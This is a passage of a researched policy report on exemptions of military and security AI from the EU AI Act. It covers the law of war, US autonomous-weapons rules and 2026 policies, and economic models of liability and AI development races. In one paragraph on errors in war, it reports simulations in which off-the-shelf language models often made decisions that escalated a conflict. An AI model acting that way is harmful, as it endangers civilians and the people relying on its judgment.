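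The Court rejected that argument by looking at who handled the data. If an intelligence service collects data without involving a company, EU privacy law does not apply. If the state orders a telephone company to store or transmit data, EU law already regulates what the company is doing, so the order has to comply with EU law even if the government says its purpose is national security.

The judgments limited surveillance for national security without banning it. States may not require companies to store or transmit everyone's data indiscriminately, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal*. The Court allowed an exception for serious threats to national security, if a state stores no more data, and for no longer, than is strictly necessary. Scholars disagree about how much this protected privacy. Tzanou and Karyda ask in the subtitle of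 *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net* whether the rulings were "one step forward two steps back".

Vogiatzoglou thinks the AI Act departs from these rulings. The Court exempted only what the state does alone, while the Act also exempts companies that work for the state. Suppose an intelligence agency pays a software company to search phone records with AI. EU law would apply under the Court's reasoning because a company is involved, but the Act would still exempt the search. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which outranks an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act. The Court could therefore narrow the exemption if somebody brought a suitable case.

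Vogiatzoglou says only that the exemption "arguably" conflicts with the case law, and that caution seems right. The Court of Justice of the EU was interpreting the 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it did not follow an older ruling of its own that had placed a transfer of data for fighting terrorism outside EU data-protection law. It explained that the older ruling concerned a different directive, which excluded security matters "in a general way". A government could argue that the AI Act's exemption is general too, and that lawmakers may decide how far a new law reaches. Vogiatzoglou could reply that the Court reads every security exception to EU law strictly. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) themselves call the scope of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

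The rulings matter for AI even if the exemption survives, because EU data-protection law still applies when an exempt AI system uses personal data that a private company collected in the EU. According to Vogiatzoglou, the law doesn't cover only those systems that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. It therefore protects a person in Lyon whose phone company's records go into an intelligence agency's software, but offers little to someone in a war zone outside Europe, where an army is most likely to use AI to choose targets.

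On the argument about authority, the judgments show only that national responsibility for security does not free companies from every EU duty. Cheverton's "could never" is therefore too strong if it covers the private firms that supply security agencies. But the judgments concern surveillance, and they give the EU no power to regulate tanks or the soldiers inside them.

### Errors in war

The argument about adversaries assumes that AI with fewer rules will give an army an advantage. Critics reply that such AI may fail, and that mistakes in war kill people. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain why such failures are hard to prevent. Most of the researchers are at Harvard University, and Paul Lushenko teaches at the US Army War College.

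Their main concern is brittleness, the sharp drop in performance when a model meets conditions its training data did not cover, even if the change may look trivial to a person. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Engineers who train a system on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe may improve it there and make it worse in the tropics. Commanders may not notice, because they can't see how the model reaches its conclusions. An armed robot on a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. Several of these cases are hypothetical, but engineers know the underlying weakness well from civilian AI.

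Khlaaf and colleagues point to Gaza, where Israel's armed forces used AI systems called Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy to help choose targets. They write that the systems relied on faulty personal data and contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. This example supports the claim that errors in military AI are grave. But they say none of the three is a general-purpose model, so the example provides little evidence about the commercial models that are their main subject. For those models, they cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that escalated a conflict.

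Supporters can fairly reply that armies already have strong reasons to test their weapons. A weapon that fails can get their own soldiers killed, and defence ministries impose standards before they buy. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Besliu that this isn't enough for systems that keep changing, which need continuing checks. Armies also have less incentive to prevent harm to foreign civilians, because they bear all the consequences when a drone misses a tank but far fewer when it hits a foreign family's car.

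Simmons-Edler and colleagues agree that fear of losing an advantage makes governments reluctant to regulate alone. They warn that the same fear can lead a government to overestimate what AI weapons can do and spend heavily on them, which pushes its rivals to do the same. They also expect civilian science to suffer, because civilian AI is so easy to adapt for war that governments may restrict what researchers publish and where they travel. They want separate rules for AI-powered weapons, written with the help of AI researchers, rather than an extension of civilian AI law to armies.

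A supporter of exemption could accept that proposal. It conflicts only with the stronger view that armed forces need no new rules at all.

### Rules that governments make for others

Critics answer the argument about treaties by saying the exemption is unfair. The governments that would have to sign the treaties would escape the duties, while requiring a small software company to document its products. Fanucci and Connolly ask why a military label should free a system from the impact assessments and minimum transparency expected of civilian AI. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) repeats their warning that a government could "resuscitate" a system the Act bans by using it only for national security.

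ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, objected on behalf of several organisations that the Act's whole purpose was to set minimum common rules. During the final negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty, CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* urged governments to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. CAIDP relied on news reports for its claim that states outside the Council were trying to weaken the text.

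Unfairness doesn't prove that a fairer treaty was possible. Fanucci and Connolly concede that each state could still regulate its own military AI, but they doubt this would work because a government planning its defence has to consider what the United States, China and Russia will do. The same pressure would discourage a government from signing a common rule, so their reasoning partly supports the case for an exemption.

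However, they asked only for an end to blanket exemptions and for risk and impact assessments before and during use. A state could carry out these assessments without showing them to a rival, so governments that would refuse limits on their weapons might accept a duty to assess them. The argument about treaties doesn't distinguish between such limits and a duty to assess.

The argument also fits the AI Act poorly. An EU regulation binds every member state once the EU adopts it, so no single government can decline to sign. But a large enough group of governments can still block or weaken a law in the Council of the EU.

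Exempting military AI can also be a first step toward regulating it. When the US ambassador to the UN introduced the American resolution on AI, she suggested that it might serve as a model for talks on military uses, according to Cheverton. Supporters of the exemption can cite this as a reason to start with civilian AI. Critics will ask when the military talks will produce something binding.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

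Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk to foreign civilians a country may accept to protect its own. Most of the rest depends on facts that neither side has established.

The two sides disagree about how much military AI runs on models that civilians also use. If most of it does, an exemption for exclusively military systems will be hard to apply. If armies mostly use systems built only for them, the wording of the EU AI Act could work well. The two sides also disagree about how often military tools reach the police, and whether anyone checks the tools when they do. Ajanovic describes such transfers as routine, but Besliu documented no breach of the Act.

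The secrecy argument depends on how much an inspector with security clearance would have to see and how likely a leak would be. The argument about military advantage depends on whether outside testing would harm an army more through delay than it would help by preventing failures. Both questions are open, and there is little evidence yet from Europe about the burden of testing, because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems haven't started.

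Nobody knows which governments would reject a treaty that required them to assess military AI but didn't limit its use. The largest factual disagreement is over whether the law of war and the armed forces' own standards already catch dangerous errors. If they do, the exemption mostly prevents duplication, but if they don't, the people most exposed to those errors have the least protection.

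## The rules that apply to military AI instead

When a law exempts military AI, armed forces must still follow the law of war and their own governments' policies, and many governments have also endorsed declarations on military AI. Whether these rules replace what the exemption removes depends on the duty. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and check a product, while the law of war mostly regulates attacks and leaves each state to decide how to check the software behind them.

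### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest statement of the law on attacks. It has more than 170 member states, but the United States, Israel and India never joined. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind these three countries as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. The duties also cover autonomous weapons, as the Turkish news site Anews notes in its account of the UN talks on such weapons. In November 2026, governments at those talks agreed only to continue them for two more years.

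Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects such as tanks or ammunition stores. The law sets no minimum accuracy for software that helps identify these targets. A program that mistakes one truck in ten for a rocket launcher isn't automatically illegal, but its error rate matters because its users need good grounds for believing that the vehicle they attack is a launcher.

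Under the proportionality rule, a commander must weigh civilian harm against a concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or should have known at the time, so the number of civilians killed doesn't by itself determine whether a strike was lawful. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it can't settle how many civilian deaths destroying a command post would justify, because the law gives no formula for that.

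The rule on precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The law therefore requires more of a planner with a day to prepare than of a crew under fire.

Autonomous weapons make all three duties harder to meet. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. A commander can hardly weigh the harm to people near a target without knowing where the target will be. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that these weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. An armed force can reduce the problem by confining a weapon to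 a small area and a short time, or to places with few civilians, such as the open sea.

People harmed by an unlawful attack have little recourse under the law of war. Prosecutors generally have to prove that a suspect acted intentionally or, in some courts, recklessly, so an officer who honestly and reasonably relied on faulty software has probably committed no crime. A state that breaks Additional Protocol I may owe compensation, but the right to claim it normally belongs to another state, not the victim's family. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, although the armed forces may make voluntary payments.

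### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the closest military equivalent to the checks a civilian product must pass before sale. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects.

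The duty to review weapons falls on the state, so a manufacturer doesn't have to do anything under Article 36 unless its government asks. The reviewers are usually the state's own military or defence-ministry lawyers, with advice from engineers and doctors. No international body receives their conclusions, and the state needn't publish them. Only a minority of member states have disclosed that they have a standing review procedure.

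The US Department of Defense's directive on weapons that can act without an operator, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires the armed services to arrange a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify such a weapon. The review must cover US law and international law, in particular the law of war.

A one-time legal review is less reliable for weapons that use AI. A rifle that lawyers approve this year will behave the same way next year, but a target-recognition model may behave differently after a software update or in a new region. Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon "new", so each state decides when to repeat the review.

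Reviewers may also have little time. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days from when the lawyers receive the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should count delay as a risk in itself. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Ten days may be enough to review a familiar interceptor with good test data, but it is a short time to understand the errors of a new model, which the memo also covers.

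### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets conditions on how the department develops and uses these weapons.

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system.

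Every covered weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment doesn't require manual control, so a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding where, when, how and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

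The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is. Flexibility is useful in practice because a ship's crew facing twenty missiles can't approve each interception separately. But it is hard to show that a weapon has failed a standard with no fixed content, and the officials who apply this standard work for the department that wants the weapon.

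The directive's testing rules are more specific. Testers must check a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must examine later changes to the software, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for new tests. These rules address the brittleness that worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues, but they don't set a maximum error rate. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

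Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the officials verify that the design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they verify that tests and training have shown that the weapon works as planned, that someone will monitor it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

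Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects, or weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. Many of the counter-drone weapons in Hegseth's memo probably fall within these exceptions, so the legal and safety reviews he wants to speed up are among the main remaining checks on them.

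The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the weapon's description, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An earlier defence act requires yearly reports to the same committees, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

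Outsiders know very little about how often senior review takes place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet needed senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years or officials had waived the review for any that did. The department was no more open about the reviews after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

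Congress may know more, but its access depends on the department's cooperation. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has disputed or refused to follow some instructions in recent defence acts, and that Congress can respond only with its own powers, such as withholding money. The essay's examples don't concern AI.

### The policies of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims at "military AI dominance" (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy and two other memoranda as a plan for "wartime speed". In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the danger of moving too slowly would "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the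 harm from AI that doesn't behave quite as its users intend.

The strategy redefines "responsible AI", which had been the Pentagon's term for its safety and ethics programme. According to Defense One (2026), a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" bars models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

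A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it, including testing rules that the Deputy Secretary's waiver doesn't cover. It is unclear whether the department would have to tell Congress, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive and the board's power doesn't come from the directive.

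The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on military and security AI that President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or restrict a system that the armed forces depend on.

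NSPM-11 also rescinds President Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Biden's policy had listed forbidden uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national-security systems and add a classified annex. Like most presidential directives, NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

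Observers disagree about the direction of NSPM-11. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in the memorandum and in an executive order on AI security from the same week. Both views have some support in the text, which calls for more testing than the January strategy emphasised but removes existing limits before their replacements are ready. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* highlights the memorandum's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use.

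NSPM-11 also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. No news of an updated version had emerged by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. A 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

### Staff and money for enforcement

Most of the evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO auditors asked officials about ten of these uses, including systems that recognise targets automatically.

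Most of the ten projects had at least begun to follow the department's six responsible-AI principles from 2021, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. But four officials told GAO that their project's requirements didn't align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a republished NPR story. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. The principles were never strict rules, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called them "a memo."

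By February 2026, the Chief Digital and AI Office had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division, and it told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

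The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has a more direct role in weapons testing. It sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges the results, and it doesn't answer to the managers trying to get a weapon into service. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate bill described in the same article would give the office more duties for autonomous weapons.

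The cut is only a proposal, because Congress decides the budget. It wouldn't end testing, since the armed services conduct much of it themselves, but it would weaken the checks on those tests while the department is trying to deploy AI faster. The testing rules already had weaknesses. In a separate review, GAO found that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The proposed cut weakens the case for exempting military AI on the grounds that the armed forces' own standards will catch dangerous errors.

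### Declarations that bind nobody

The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was first published in February 2023 and revised that November. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. China and Russia were not among them. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader than Directive 3000.09. The declaration has no inspectors, reporting requirements or penalties.

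The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, around 60 states endorsed the final texts. The United States supported both, while China supported only the first. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

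The two countries with the largest AI industries no longer endorse a non-binding text, which counts against the argument that softer terms will bring in the strongest powers. The falling number of endorsements doesn't prove that armed forces have become less careful, because a state can endorse principles and ignore them.

### Six civilian duties and their military equivalents

The table compares duties that civilian law places on makers and users of high-risk AI with the closest military rules. Its national rules are American because the US armed forces publish more of their rules than most others do.

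| Civilian duty | Nearest military equivalent | Does it bind? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Legal review under Article 36; US safety, legal and senior reviews | Article 36 binds members of Additional Protocol I. US rules bind the department, which can waive senior review | Rarely. States seldom publish reviews, though US defence committees receive some information |
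| Documentation | Directive 3000.09 requires technology and data that relevant personnel can audit | Yes, for covered US weapons | No. The records stay inside the department |
| Human oversight | Duty to verify targets; "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, but neither rule sets a minimum | Only with access to operational records |
| Outside checking | Pentagon testing office; GAO audits | Testing binds for covered US weapons. The law of war requires no outside inspector | Partly. GAO publishes audits, but few test results on AI weapons are public |
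| Public disclosure | Reports to Congress on waivers and on lethal autonomous weapons | Yes, by statute, but the duty is to inform committees | Only if the committees or the department release them |
| Remedy for victims | Compensation between states; voluntary payments | Between states only. Individuals usually can't claim | Payments sometimes become public, but the reasons for a strike rarely do |

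Military rules most resemble civilian law on risk assessment and human oversight, where binding duties exist, and least resemble it on public disclosure and remedy. The EU's AI Act lets a person complain to a regulator about a civilian system, and liability and discrimination law may offer compensation. A family whose house is destroyed in an AI-assisted strike may never learn that AI was used.

### An officer with seconds to decide

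Suppose a program in a command post analyses drone video and intercepted phone data. It marks a building on an officer's screen and recommends a strike. The officer has ten seconds to approve or reject the recommendation before the next one appears. The ten-second limit is hypothetical, but the Pentagon's Maven system does part of this work. GAO describes it as detecting and identifying objects in imagery to help commands locate them.

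Under the law of war, the officer must have reasonable grounds to treat the building as a military target and must consider the civilians inside. Which precautions are feasible depends on why the officer has only ten seconds. If the target is a launcher about to fire, a quick decision may be the best anyone can make. If the army chose the pace to strike more targets each day, it could have allowed more time, and the commanders who designed the process share the duty to take precautions. But the law sets no minimum time for the decision.

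Article 36 applies only if the program counts as a new means or method of warfare. A government could reasonably count it as one, because the program shapes whom the army attacks. But the government could also classify the program as an intelligence tool and skip the review, and no outside body would correct it.

Directive 3000.09 may not apply, because it covers only weapon systems. If the program is separate software that only sends people a list, the Pentagon can treat it as outside the directive. If it is part of a weapon, the weapon is probably semi-autonomous. That category expressly includes weapons that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them, as long as the operator controls which ones are selected. The rules on testing, training and human judgment would then apply, but the weapon would not need senior review.

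The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by how its designers intend it to work, and it sets no minimum time for approval. A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if the officer using it exercises little judgment and approves every recommendation without looking. Approving a whole category, such as every truck of a certain model, is different because the directive doesn't accept a general class of targets as an operator's selection. A weapon designed to find and attack those trucks by itself would be autonomous and would normally require senior review.

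The Pentagon's responsible-AI principles and the Political Declaration cover the program whether or not it is a weapon, but a victim can't enforce either. NSPM-11 requires controllable AI and accountable commanders, but it isn't enforceable in court. The broadest rules in this case are therefore the least enforceable. The law of war is an exception, but it applies mainly to the strike, not to the quality of the software.

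*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A broad definition could burden ordinary mapping or translation tools, so officials would have to limit it to software that proposes specific people or objects for attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing categories, which people routinely confuse. The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could adopt either approach, and could also require the armed forces to record how long officers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject.

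## The case that profit undermines safety and the case that it can serve safety

Frontier developers have no general exemption from AI law, and people they harm can try to sue them, so the complaint about profit is mainly about incentives. Critics argue that a company can obey the law, employ conscientious people and still take more risk than the public would accept. Defenders of the market answer that unsafe products are bad for business.

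### Harm that a company doesn't pay for

Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident from 3% to 1%. Expected harm, which is the cost of the accident multiplied by its probability, would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion, so society would gain more than the precaution costs. But a developer with $20 billion can't lose more than that. The precaution would reduce its own expected loss by 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion, so it would decline to spend the $1 billion if it cared only about money.

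Economists have studied for decades how people and companies behave when they are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay everything a court might order them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that it shouldn't build, because it would never pay most of the billions in losses the plant could cause. Once the plant is running, the company may also spend too little on safety. An AI developer could likewise train a model that it shouldn't train, or test a worthwhile model too little.

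Limited liability adds to the problem. Shareholders generally can't lose more than they invested, so if damages bankrupt a company, its victims can't claim the shareholders' other property. A parent company can also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, though courts occasionally make the parent pay. Lawmakers accept this because few people would invest in a company they don't run if they could lose their homes when it failed.

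The effect of limited liability depends on the size of the company. In the example, the precaution is worth its cost once the developer has $50 billion to lose, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. The largest technology companies are worth many times that and could pay for the whole accident. Limited liability therefore explains more about smaller developers than about the largest ones, unless the catastrophe is too large for any company to pay for.

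A developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a developer that takes the $1 billion precaution might owe nothing after an accident. It would then compare $1 billion with 3% of its assets, and the precaution would be worth taking if those assets were about $33 billion or more. The developer with $20 billion would still decline. Shavell concludes that negligence rules make the problem less severe, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse when precautions cost money rather than effort, as most of a developer's precautions do.

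Other refinements also make the size of the effect uncertain. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some people who could lose everything will spend more on care than people who could afford the damages, because they fear ruin. These models mostly describe individuals, but Shavell (2005) expects many of his conclusions, though not all, to apply to firms.

A rich company may also escape paying because nobody can trace the harm to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. If victims could prove the cause of only one accident in four, even a developer with $100 billion would save just $0.5 billion by taking the $1 billion precaution. The report's example of harm to outsiders is AI that gives customers the sexual images they ask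 for and harms the people pictured, who did not consent.

### The race to be first

Even a company that would pay for all the harm it caused might cut corners to stay ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Later researchers have often extended the model.

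Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Less safety raises the chance of winning because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

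A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. However, the team already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it wins it now faces a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

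*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding rivals or increasing the enmity between teams lowers safety. A higher *µ* raises safety because differences in skill then matter more and cutting corners helps less.

The table gives the probability of disaster calculated from the model's formulas when *µ* is 1. At that value, a team gains as much by abandoning all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

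| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra rivals increase the risk in every column, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

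Armstrong and colleagues had expected more rivals and more enmity to increase the danger, but they were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. If every capability is public, the leading team can see how close the second team is and lower its safety in response, which it could not do without that information. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leading team lowers its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

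The model leaves out much of a real market, including customers, courts and regulators. Each team chooses its level of safety once, there is a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. A disaster harms every team equally. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to work well in the real world, in which case precautions would not simply slow the team down.

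The main published criticism is of the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption because research involves luck. In their version, two states race for a military technology, and a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead improves the odds a lot, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

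Their version also weakens the conclusion about information. When a race isn't very decisive, the two sides are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. They cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close and compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and the second effect is larger. So the race model gives little support to the idea that secrecy makes developers safer. The finding that danger rises with the reward for being slightly ahead is more robust.

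### When profit-seeking firms slow down

In recent models, firms have more ways to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and public institutions improve. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

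If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they restrain themselves, because the leader would rather pause until safety catches up than lose everything. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. This restraint doesn't require altruism, so the model is a good counterexample to the claim that competition always leads to recklessness. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that is unacceptable to the public.

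Restraint is also harder if a firm can hide its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building a system and releasing it lets a firm gain a larger lead before its rival can respond. This concern is realistic because developers often have more capable models internally than they sell.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and a smaller share on safety, as more firms join. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would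 harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that slows every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. But executives may also want regulation because it would burden competitors, as Just Security suspects, so their motive can't be inferred from the request alone.

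The economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes developers' desire to win from their failure to account for harm to others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan imagines three developers in a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

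The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a developer accepts it. Under the common rule, developers accept another month if it lowers the accumulated risk by at least 0.25%, which compensates them for receiving their money later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% is the same compensation, 0.5% arises because the developer ignores the risk its speed imposes on the other two, and the remaining 7.5% comes from the commercial prize for arriving first.

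If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule would shrink by 91%. If developers still competed for the prize but counted all the risk they impose on one another, the gap would shrink by 61%. These reductions overlap because the reward for speed and the uncounted risk multiply each other, so the prize alone doesn't explain 91% of the gap.

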